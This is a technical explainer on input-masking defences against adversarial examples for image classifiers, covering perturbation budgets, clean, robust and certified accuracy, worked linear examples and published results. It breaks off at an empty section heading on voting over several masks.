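# How much input an adversarial defence can hide before it harms accuracy

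## Adversarial examples, masks and the accuracies that are measured

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, or in one small region, so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would typically still label it correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates demonstrations on spam filters to 2004 and efficient attacks on neural networks to 2013. Some defences hide part of the input from the classifier so that any changes there have no effect. This also removes genuine information that the classifier needs to label inputs nobody has attacked.

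Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an example that many introductions still use. They took a photograph of a panda and moved the pixel values up or down by .007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. People cannot tell the altered picture from the original. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the classifier's answer changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

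The attack needs very little calculation. For each pixel value, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss J (the error score that training reduces), and then shifts all the values at once by a step of size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the size of the effect as the sum of many small changes. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size a, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by ε·a·n, which grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a were 0.01 (an invented figure), changing each value by 0.007 could shift the output by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

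### What the attacker may change

A claim of robustness means little without a perturbation budget, the limit on the attacker's change.

A dense budget limits how much each pixel value can change but lets the attacker change all of them, as in the panda case. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, allows changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Some work limits the Euclidean length of the change instead, which also lets the attacker change every pixel.

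A sparse budget caps the number of pixels an attacker can change, but not how much each one can change. The cap can be as low as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020), a network that looks for dividing cells in tissue images had an average confidence of 0.96 on images containing dividing cells. After the attack the median was 0.1, though at least one image still scored 0.83. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a colour pixel once however many of its three channels the attacker alters, while some other papers count each channel separately, so a budget of "16 pixels" may differ between papers.

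A patch budget lets the attacker change one region of the image however they like. Patch attacks are the easiest kind to carry out in the physical world. NIST describes an attack in which researchers fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) note that the usual formula for an adversarial example, a change with a small norm, does not cover patches, because anyone can see a patch. They add a broader condition, that people still give the image its original label.

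How much of an attack a mask can hide depends on the kind of budget the attacker has. A well-placed mask can cover a whole patch, and a random mask may happen to cover every pixel that a sparse attack altered. Under a dense attack, the visible pixels still carry some of the change.

### From input to masked input

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) write this type of defence as h(g(x)), where g transforms the input and the classifier h labels the result. They want g to remove the adversarial change, keep enough information for a correct label, and still work when the attacker knows something about the defence. The first two aims conflict when g works by hiding part of the input.

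With a mask, the transformation goes as follows. An input x arrives. The defence draws a mask m at random or computes one, by a fixed rule or with a trained network whose loss terms control the mask's size. The mask holds one value per position, where 1 keeps the position and 0 hides it. The defence then puts a neutral value u into the hidden positions, and the classifier receives

m · x + (1 − m) · u

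with the multiplication done position by position. Take four grey pixels, x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1), a mask m = (1, 0, 1, 0) and a fill of u = 0.5. The classifier receives (0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5). If an attacker raises the second pixel from 0.2 to 0.3, the classifier receives exactly the same four numbers and the attack has achieved nothing. If the attacker raises the first pixel, the whole change gets through. (This assumes that the mask stays put. When the defence computes m from x, a change to x can also move the mask.) The masking rate, the share of the input that the mask hides, is 50% here.

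A soft mask takes values between 0 and 1, so it scales pixels instead of removing them. With m = 0.5 at the second pixel, the classifier would receive 0.35 on the honest input and 0.40 on the attacked one, which keeps half of the honest signal and half of the attacker's change. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) uses the same formula to explain classifiers, by finding the parts of an image that a prediction depends on. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the continuous mask in that method as a stand-in for a binary one. A continuous mask is easier to optimise because gradient-based methods can move a value from 0.4 to 0.5 but cannot make it jump from 0 to 1.

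Papers differ on what 0 and 1 mean in a mask. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) uses 0 to keep a feature and 1 to replace it with noise. Anyone who copies a formula between this convention and the opposite one without swapping the values will hide the part they meant to keep.

The fill value u affects how much the classifier can learn from the remaining pixels. Black is a poor choice if it also occurs naturally in the images, because the classifier cannot tell a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi avoid this by storing each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so that white is (1, 0), black is (0, 1) and a hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no real colour can produce. They also tried filling hidden pixels with the average grey of the training images instead. This lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, from 96.72% to 96.27% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits,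 and from 78.25% to 77.71% on CIFAR-10. They suggest the difference is small because few real pixels have exactly the average value, so hidden pixels are still recognisable.

Random colours are a much worse fill because the classifier cannot distinguish them from real pixels. Levine and Feizi calculated the loss of information for images of ImageNet size, under the simplifying assumption that all pixel values are equally likely. Keeping 14,521 values and marking the rest as hidden preserves 116,168 bits about the original image. Keeping about a tenth of the values, which is nearly the same number, and randomising the rest preserves roughly 50,590 bits, less than half as much.

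A defence can also mask tokens or internal features instead of pixels. A vision transformer, a common type of image network, cuts the picture into squares and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes as a unit. If the squares are 16 by 16 pixels, hiding one token hides 256 pixels. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and a hidden token is usually replaced with a reserved placeholder. To mask internal features, the defence waits until the network has computed several layers, then multiplies the resulting values by the mask, which normally sets the hidden ones to zero. By then the earlier layers have mixed the input, so a change to one pixel may have reached many features. A feature mask therefore cannot just cover the part of the input the attacker changed, but it can weaken features that respond strongly to the attack.

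### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs with the defence switched on. The classifier's accuracy without the defence would not include the accuracy lost to the defence.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tabulates ImageNet models under two attacks with the same 4/255 budget: PGD100, which improves its change to the image step by step, and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A wide residual network from 2024 scores 48.4% under PGD100 and 42.4% under AutoAttack. A small transformer from 2022 scores 46.0% and 43.1%, so the two models swap places when the attack changes, though by a slim margin and on a sample of 1,000 images. A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit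 on how the model would do against the best possible attack. For this reason, NIST asks for tests with strong adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. It is the share of inputs that the classifier is guaranteed to label correctly under every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented. If the proof relies on random sampling, the guarantee holds only with high confidence, which Levine and Feizi set at 95% for each image. For the same model, budget and images, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the robust accuracy, apart from sampling error.

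Accuracy under the worst possible attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. This gives a quick check on published numbers. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) tests a patch defence that hides the most influential 10% of pixels, and reports 95.6% accuracy on clean images but 97.9% on images with the largest of its three patch sizes. Unless the two figures come from different images, the patch in that test was not the worst possible attack. The mask probably covers the patch when there is one, and part of the object when there is not.

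Robust accuracy can be much higher than certified accuracy. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser, a defence that moves masks across an image and compares the classifier's predictions, against patches covering 2.4% of the image. With one network, the defence labelled 72.8% of the attacked signs correctly and certified 1.7%. Training the network on masked images raised those figures to 80.9% and 53.5%, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The 80.9% may be too high because the attack targeted the network without its defence. The 53.5% holds for any patch within the size limit.

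An invented example shows how badly a single number can mislead. Suppose a task has ten equally common classes, and a defence can hide different shares of the input:

| Share of input hidden | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 5% | 0% | 90 |
| 50% | 88% | 60% | 30% | 28 |
| 90% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 5 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

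Each accuracy column has a different winner, and the defence that hides everything wins the last one. It gives the classifier the same blank for every input, so the classifier always returns the same label. No attack can change that label, but the defence is useless because the classifier is right only one time in ten. Guo and colleagues measure an attack's success by the share of predictions it changes, and the blank input would look perfect on that measure too. Robust accuracy alone can also mislead. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) constructs a two-class problem in which a classifier that always answers "positive" achieves the lowest possible robust error but has a large error on natural inputs.

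How much clean accuracy is worth giving up depends on how often attacks happen. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. In the invented table, if a fraction p of inputs is adversarial, the undefended classifier is right on 95 − 90p percent of inputs, and the classifier with half its input hidden is right on 88 − 28p percent. The defence is better only when p exceeds about 11%. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to just over 1%.

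A proper comparison also needs the clean accuracy of an undefended model. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 186 models from RobustBench, all defended by training on adversarial examples rather than by masking, and found that papers seldom report this figure. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, the defended models average 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy. Undefended models of the same or similar design average 7.6 points higher in clean accuracy. Bunzel reports the loss in clean accuracy and the gain in robust accuracy as separate numbers.

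Masking defences face the same trade-off, in part because classifiers rely on features that help on unmodified inputs but that attackers can manipulate, as *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) argues. But the loss of accuracy varies widely. Levine and Feizi hid all but 45 of the 784 pixels in each masked copy of a handwritten digit, a masking rate of 94%, and still classified 96.7% of digits correctly, against 99.1% for an ordinary network. (Thousands of differently masked copies vote on each digit, so the whole system reads far more than 45 pixels.) With 5 pixels per copy, accuracy fell to 32%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a masking rate of 93% lowered accuracy by about 15 points. *Concept-Based Masking* hides much less but picks influential pixels, and raising its masking rate from 6% to 10% lowered clean accuracy from 97.9% to 95.6%. The masking rate alone clearly does not predict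 the loss of accuracy, so an explanation must also account for what the defence hides.

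## Why hiding input weakens both the attack and the classifier

Write y for the label, x for the input and z for the masked input that reaches the classifier. The defence computes z from x without access to y, so z cannot hold any information about y that x lacks. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(z, y) ≤ I(x, y)

Here, I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality also holds for random masks, as long as the random draw does not depend on the label.

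Hiding input also can't raise the clean accuracy of an ideal classifier. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove for two classes that the ideal classifier of the masked input z makes at least as many errors as the ideal classifier of the full input x. This is because a classifier given x can apply the mask itself and then use whatever rule works on z. Accuracy stays the same only when the visible part identifies the class as reliably as the whole input does.

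Real classifiers learn from limited data and sometimes do better with less input. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes that form overlapping clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and compress them to 1,000 dimensions without reducing the distance between the class averages. In one setting with 10,000 training examples, their formula gives an error of about 26.0% before compression and 24.5% after. The gain disappears as the training set grows. Their compression removes only directions in which the classes do not differ. The closest equivalent in masking would be a mask over irrelevant background, so the result does not justify masking part of the object.

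None of this rules out a gain in robust accuracy, because the attacker chooses the change after seeing which features the classifier relies on.

### A worked example

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature with mean 1.5y and 100 weak features with mean 0.3y, all with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1. The attacker has a dense budget and may move every feature by up to 0.4. The classifier multiplies each visible feature by its weight, 1.5 for the strong feature and 0.3 for the weak ones, and predicts the sign of the sum. No other weighting is more accurate on unattacked inputs.

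When an input has label +1 and everything is visible, the strong feature adds 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to the average score, and each of the 100 weak features adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The average score is therefore 2.25 + 9 = 11.25. The variance is also 11.25, so the standard deviation is 3.35. The average is thus 3.35 standard deviations above zero, and the classifier is right 99.96% of the time.

The strongest attack within the budget lowers every feature by 0.4, which lowers the score by 0.4 × (1.5 + 100 × 0.3) = 12.6. The average score falls to −1.35, or 0.40 standard deviations below zero, and accuracy falls to 34%. For label −1, the signs reverse but the magnitudes and accuracy are the same, so 34% is the classifier's exact worst-case accuracy.

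The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Visible features | Average honest score | Standard deviation | Shift by the attacker | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and 100 weak | 11.25 | 3.35 | 12.6 | 99.96% | 34% |
| Strong and 50 weak | 6.75 | 2.60 | 6.6 | 99.5% | 52% |
| Strong and 10 weak | 3.15 | 1.77 | 1.8 | 96% | 78% |
| Strong alone | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.6 | 93% | 86% |
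| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The weak features supply 80% of the honest score (9 of 11.25) but 95% of the attacker's shift (12 of 12.6). Each weak feature adds 0.09 to the score and lets the attacker subtract 0.12, while the strong feature adds 2.25 and lets the attacker subtract only 0.60. Hiding the weak features therefore lowers clean accuracy by seven points and raises robust accuracy by 52 points. If the strong feature is hidden as well, the classifier can only guess at random.

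The gain from masking depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can move each feature by only 0.2, robust accuracy is 93% with everything visible and 90% with the strong feature alone, so the mask lowers both clean and robust accuracy. A soft mask that multiplies the weak features by about 0.38, with the classifier's weights unchanged, does better, giving 99.9% clean and 95% robust accuracy. (A classifier retrained on the scaled features could undo the scaling.) The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is also milder here because the two classes are equally common. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) work out the best robust classifiers for normally distributed classes like these and find that the trade-off grows when one class is more common than the other.

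By the data-processing inequality, hiding features cannot add information about the label, and this holds on attacked inputs too. After the 0.4 attack, the weak features still carry information about the label, but their mean is now −0.1y, which has the opposite sign to the label. A classifier designed for this exact attack could give them small negative weights and reach 93% accuracy, compared with 86% for the strong feature alone. However, its accuracy on clean inputs would be only 18%, and the attacker would respond by pushing the weak features in the other direction, which would reduce its accuracy to almost zero. Masking the weak features permanently discards their information, but it helps because the attacker can no longer use them.

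### Why random hiding does not help against a dense attack

The masks in the table rely on knowing which features are weak, and the defender may not know this. Suppose the defence instead hides half of the features at random, so that 50 weak features stay visible and the strong one stays visible half of the time. Clean accuracy is 99.5% when the strong feature is visible and 98% when it is hidden, an average of about 99%. Robust accuracy is 52% when the strong feature is visible and 24% when it is hidden, an average of about 38%.

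The increase from 34% to 38% only reflects a drift towards guessing. If a random mask keeps a share q of the features, the average honest score falls to 11.25q and the attacker's shift falls to 12.6q, so the shift is always 1.12 times the honest score. The noise shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the square root of q, which leaves the average attacked score about 0.40√q standard deviations below zero. As q approaches zero, accuracy therefore approaches 50%. With the smaller budget of 0.2, robust accuracy starts above 50%, so hiding half of the features at random lowers it, from 93% to 83%.

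Lowering every feature is the best attack on every mask, so the attacker does not need to know which features are hidden. Averaging the scores over many random masks does not help either, because it multiplies each feature's contribution by q. The totals therefore have the same signs as with no mask, and the accuracies return to 99.96% and 34%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion about images in *ME-Net*. They call plain random masking "almost certain to fail" because it destroys the information in the image as much as it destroys the attack, and their defence adds a step that reconstructs the image from the remaining pixels.

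Unlike in the example, neighbouring pixels in real images often have nearly the same value, so a random mask can hide most of them with little loss of clean accuracy. This explains why Levine and Feizi could still classify heavily masked digits. But the repetition does not weaken a dense attack. If ten pixels are exact copies and the attacker raises each by 0.4, the average of any five of them also rises by 0.4.

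A mask improves the ratio of evidence to attack only if it removes a larger share of the attack than of the evidence. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) converts the image to N wavelet coefficients, which describe it as a sum of localised patterns, then keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. A handful of large coefficients hold most of a typical image, while a dense attack spreads over all N. If the image consists of only K patterns, the classifier's score on the clean image does not change, and an attack designed without regard to the defence has roughly K/N of its original effect. If the attacker knows the defence, the bound on the attack's effect is looser by a factor that grows slowly with N.

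They tested this on the easy task of telling the digit 3 from the digit 7, with pixel values from −1 to 1 and an attack budget of 0.25. The attack lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 0%. With 2% of the coefficients kept, accuracy fell by about 1 point under an attack designed without regard to the defence and about 4 points under one that was designed with the defence in mind. The analysis assumes that the attack is too small to change which coefficients are largest, and the informed attack in the experiment is not designed to change them. Keeping fewer coefficients makes that assumption more likely to hold but distorts the image more, so the best share to keep was between 1% and 5%. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) extends the argument to neural networks by treating them as approximately linear for small changes to the input.

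### Sparse and patch attacks can miss the visible part

Random masks are much more useful against a sparse attack. If the attacker can change only one of the 101 features, but by any amount, the attack always works when every feature is visible, because one extreme value outweighs the other hundred. When the defence hides features at random, the attacker has to choose a feature without knowing whether the classifier will use it.

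| Share hidden at random | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, every feature moved by 0.4 | Robust accuracy, one feature moved by any amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 34% | 0% |
| 50% | 99% | 38% | 49% |
| 90% | 84% | 42% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 90% of the features hidden, the sparse attack misses nine times out of ten, and the classifier would have made most of the remaining errors anyway. Some values in the sparse column are higher than both of its end points, which never happens in the dense column, so hiding input from the sparse attack works better than guessing.

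A vote among many differently masked copies can improve on the 75%, because the altered feature is visible in only a tenth of the copies and the others can outvote them. In the dense case, every copy contains the attack, so there are no clean copies to outvote the rest. Voting also helps less as a sparse attacker changes more features, because a mask then has to hide all of them.

Defending against patch attacks requires masks of a different shape. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels contains 1,024 pixels, and a mask that hides each pixel with probability one half leaves about 512 of them visible, which may be enough for the attack to succeed. A mask made of large blocks can cover the whole patch. The classifier then receives only unaltered pixels and loses only the evidence under the block. That loss may be small if the patch is in a corner of the picture and large if it is on the object.

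### Whether the conflict lies in the data

The trade-off in the worked example comes from how the data are built. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* argues that something similar may be true of real tasks, and proves a limit for a simple one. The task has a strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each with mean η times the label and variance 1. If η is at least 3/√d, the average of the weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η can be as small as 0.03. An attacker who can move each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can then shift the weak features' means from 0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1, which gives them the same distribution as the other class. A change of 0.06 is too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

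Under the theorem, a classifier with a clean error of δ can have a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when it is 96%. A classifier that ignores the weak features gets 95% on both.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs where the strong feature and the weak features disagree. Without an attack, disagreement practically always means that the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, so the classifier should follow the weak ones. Under attack, disagreement means that the strong feature is right, which happens 95% of the time. The classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must treat them alike. Even with more training data, following the strong feature would gain at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost.

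The same paper includes an experiment that amounts to a fixed mask. A linear classifier is trained in the ordinary way to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, using only the pixels most correlated with the label. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.2. Beyond a certain number, adding more pixels raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy. With a few well-correlated pixels, the classifier is more robust than one trained on adversarial examples. The paper's rule of thumb is that a pixel helps under attack only if its average product with the label (+1 or −1) is at least as large as the attacker's budget. The weak features in the worked example fail this test because their average product is 0.3 and the budget is 0.4.

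On CIFAR-10, networks that see the whole image and train on adversarial examples lose clean accuracy as the budget grows. The ordinary network has 92.2% clean accuracy. Training against budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 lowers this to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. The corresponding robust accuracies are 69.9%, 57.8% and 41.9%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, object that real image classes do not overlap in the way the theorem needs. They measured the distance, defined as the largest difference in any one pixel value, from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distance is 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and 0.094 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, while the usual budget for both is 0.031. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 images, which they discarded as duplicates or very noisy.

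If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists for any attack smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible image. An attack smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same. By this measure, a perfect classifier would exist on CIFAR-10 for attacks up to 0.106.

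This proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists but gives no practical way to find one. The classifier in the proof requires access to every possible image of each class. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured distances on finite datasets, so images from different classes may lie closer together in uncollected data. Their strongest practical evidence is on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, where the conflict between accuracy and robustness practically disappears. The larger of their two networks has 99.5% clean and 86.0% robust accuracy after ordinary training, and 99.6% and 98.7% after a robust training method called TRADES. The conflict remains on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gives 93.8% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Their most robust network there, which combines TRADES with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), has 84.7% and 52.3%.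 They attribute the remaining gap to training methods that generalise poorly to new images.

The objection is convincing for these benchmarks, because the measured distances allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. But nobody has trained one for CIFAR-10, and Bunzel's comparison of defended and undefended models suggests that the gap remained in 2026.

Masking can remove the separation between classes that makes a perfect defence possible. The distance between two images is the largest difference over all pixels, so hiding pixels can reduce it but never increase it. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by 0.212 in a few places and by at most 0.05 everywhere else. If the mask hides those few places, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 can make the visible parts of both images identical, and no classifier can then label both correctly.

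### When a classifier becomes too insensitive

The attacks discussed so far leave the true label unchanged. If a change is large enough to turn one object into another, the classifier's output should change too. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers whose output stays the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly insensitive models still classify it as a 3.

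Researchers tested a published MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a dense budget of 0.4, a generous budget that lets the attacker turn black (0) into 0.4 and white (1) into 0.6. They automatically altered 100 test images to change the true label. For each one, they searched for the closest training image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used the difference between the two to guide the change. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled digits, half of which were unaltered.

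On the 100 automatic images, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time, which is excellent by the usual measure of robust accuracy. But they matched the labels people gave to the altered images only 63% of the time. On the 50 images made by hand, the model agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed among ten digits. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, not that the original label would still be right.

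Models that were more robust in the usual sense tended to do worse. On the 0.4-budget images that changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 51% of the time, while a defended model with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget agreed 8% of the time. The pattern was similar for sparse changes. The automatic attack changed people's answers on 55 of 100 images, typically by altering about 25 of the 784 pixels. The undefended network agreed with people on 80% of those images, and three defended models agreed on 38% to 58%.

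The problem does not show up in ordinary test accuracy because benchmark images are so uniform. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to the digit 8 in MNIST. This clue remains useful after a change of 0.4 per pixel, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. They found that training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the excess insensitivity, though models trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

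A mask can produce the same failure directly, because changes under it, however large, don't affect the classifier's answer. An 8 differs from a 3 mainly in the strokes on its left side. If a mask hides that side, someone can turn a 3 into an 8 and the classifier's answer will stay the same. A test that still counts "3" as correct would score this as a successful defence.

A test of a masking defence must therefore limit the attacker to changes small enough to preserve the true label. The usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 probably does so for most images; Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people. Patches are harder to judge by size alone, since even a small patch can completely cover a small object.

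## Random masks and fixed image transformations

The simplest input-transformation defences treat every image alike, either hiding a fixed share of it at random or applying a standard operation such as compression. One setting controls how much they discard. Researchers ran most of the basic experiments between 2017 and 2023, usually against an attacker who has the network's weights but does not know about the transformation. Many papers call this a grey-box attack. Attackers who knew about the transformation later defeated many of these defences, so the robust accuracies from these experiments are best read as upper limits.

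### Five transformations

Guo and colleagues tried five transformations on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard network that labels 76% of unattacked photographs correctly.

- Cropping cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224 by 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. Each square leaves out 84% of the picture.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of 8 levels instead of 256, which discards small differences in brightness.
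- JPEG compression, here at quality 75 out of 100, describes small blocks of the image as sums of wave patterns. It rounds the finest patterns most heavily, so fine texture suffers first.
- Total-variation minimisation hides a random half of the pixel values, then draws a smooth picture that roughly agrees with the other half.
- Image quilting discards every original pixel. It rebuilds the picture from a library of a million 5 by 5 patches, cut from clean training photographs, by choosing library patches that resemble the ones they replace.

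Total-variation minimisation uses a mask in the usual sense. It looks for the picture z that minimises

‖m · (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

The first term measures how far z departs from the pixels that the mask keeps, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Guo and colleagues set λ to 0.03. A larger λ gives a smoother picture, which loses more of the attack but also more edges and texture. (Their printed formula has 1 − m where this one has m, although their text keeps the pixels where m is 1. With half of the pixels hidden, both versions discard the same amount.)

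Bit-depth reduction does not, on average, shrink a small attack. Eight evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1 are 0.143 apart. If an attacker raises pixel values by 0.03, a pixel at 0.45 still rounds to 0.429, but a pixel at 0.49 rises to 0.52 and rounds to 0.571 instead of 0.429, a change of 0.143. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 21% of them cross a midpoint between levels, so the average change is 0.21 × 0.143 = 0.03, the same as before rounding. A classifier that adds up many pixels therefore receives the same total change.

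Guo and colleagues first applied the transformations to an ordinary ResNet-50. Cropping gave the right label for 40–60% of attacked images, and total-variation minimisation and quilting for 30–40%. Quilting held up well as the attack grew stronger but severely lowered clean accuracy. Cropping had an advantage because the network had already seen random crops in training. They then trained a new network for each transformation, on images transformed in the same way, and attacked those networks:

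| Transformation | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.4% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 41.1% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 66.3% | 31.4% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| Quilting | 69.7% | 39.6% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 30.5% |

FGSM is the one-step attack from the panda example, and I-FGSM repeats it in smaller steps. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest class boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a short change that causes an error. For all four attacks, the average Euclidean length of the change is 6% of the image's length.

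The three defences lose between 6 and 11 points of clean accuracy compared with the ordinary network. Quilting loses the least but does worst under three of the four attacks. Guo and colleagues plot the results for bit-depth reduction and JPEG instead of tabulating them, and call both weak in this test.

The attacker's knowledge matters more here than the choice of transformation. The network trained on quilted images correctly labelled 64–66% of the attacker's images when they were designed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, but only 31–40% when the attacker used the network's own weights. The quilting settings and the size of the attacker's changes to the images were the same in both tests.

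### A random grid at several masking rates

Guo and colleagues kept each transformation at one setting and varied the strength of the attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*, also varied the masking rate. Their defence divides an image into squares and blacks out each square independently with a fixed probability. It masks images during training, so that the network learns from incomplete images. At test time, it draws 20 masks for each image and returns the label predicted most often.

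The figures below are for VGG16, an older standard network, on CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels. The squares measure 8 by 8 pixels in training and 4 by 4 in testing, so a test image has 64 of them. In the FGSM column, the attacker's changes total at most 15 across the image's 3,072 colour values, an average of about 0.005 per value. PGD, a step-by-step attack, can change each value by up to 0.015, about half the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

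| Masking rate | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, estimated for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.18% | 63.53% | 37.16% | 53% |
| 1/3 | 85.31% | 70.17% | 49.63% | 60% |
| 1/2 | 84.59% | 78.37% | 67.64% | 66% |
| 3/4 | 82.65% | 82.63% | 81.45% | 68% |
| 4/5 | 76.14% | 85.30% | 85.63% | 65% |

At a masking rate of 4/5, accuracy under attack appears to be nine points higher than clean accuracy because Xu and colleagues measured the two on different sets of images. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy under attack excludes the network's mistakes on clean images.

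The last column gives a rough correction, the FGSM figure multiplied by clean accuracy. This assumes that the masks were on when Xu and colleagues selected the images and that every image misclassified without an attack would also be misclassified under attack. If the masks were off, the figure at 3/4 would be 70% instead of 68%. With the correction, robust accuracy peaks at a masking rate of 3/4 under both FGSM and PGD, so going from 3/4 to 4/5 seems to lower both clean and robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues also chose 3/4, but because it gave acceptable results on both kinds of image.

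Random masks helped more here than in the linear example, where they did almost nothing against a dense attack because lowering every feature was the best attack on every mask. Here, the attacker calculated the change for the network with its masks switched off. That change depends on a pattern across the whole image, which the masks break up. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues left the images whole and erased random parts of the attacker's change. For most attacks, accuracy improved significantly only after they had erased at least 60% of it.

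The retrained network offers little protection by itself. The journal version of *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* reports that a network trained with masks but tested without them has 6.13% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.01, compared with 40.29% for the ordinary network. Using masks at test time as well raises accuracy to 84.78%. Nearly all of the protection therefore comes from test-time masks that the attacker left out when computing the attack. The ordinary network's 40.29% also suggests that the attack was weak. Raising the budget by half, to 0.015, lowered that network's accuracy by only three more points, whereas a strong attack would normally keep reducing it.

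The size of the squares matters as well as the masking rate. Xu and colleagues kept the rate at 3/4 and the training squares at 8 by 8, and changed only the test squares:

| Test squares | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 pixels | 63.11% | 84.46% |
| 4 by 4 pixels | 82.65% | 81.45% |
| 8 by 8 pixels | 82.89% | 65.54% |

Large squares leave whole pieces of both the object and the attack visible, while small squares break them up. Some of the clean accuracy lost with 2 by 2 squares comes from the mismatch with training, because a network trained on 4 by 4 squares reaches 73.23% on them. The attacked column again leaves out ordinary mistakes. After the same correction as before, the 4 by 4 squares do best, at about 67% of all images against 53% and 54%.

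### Voting over several masks

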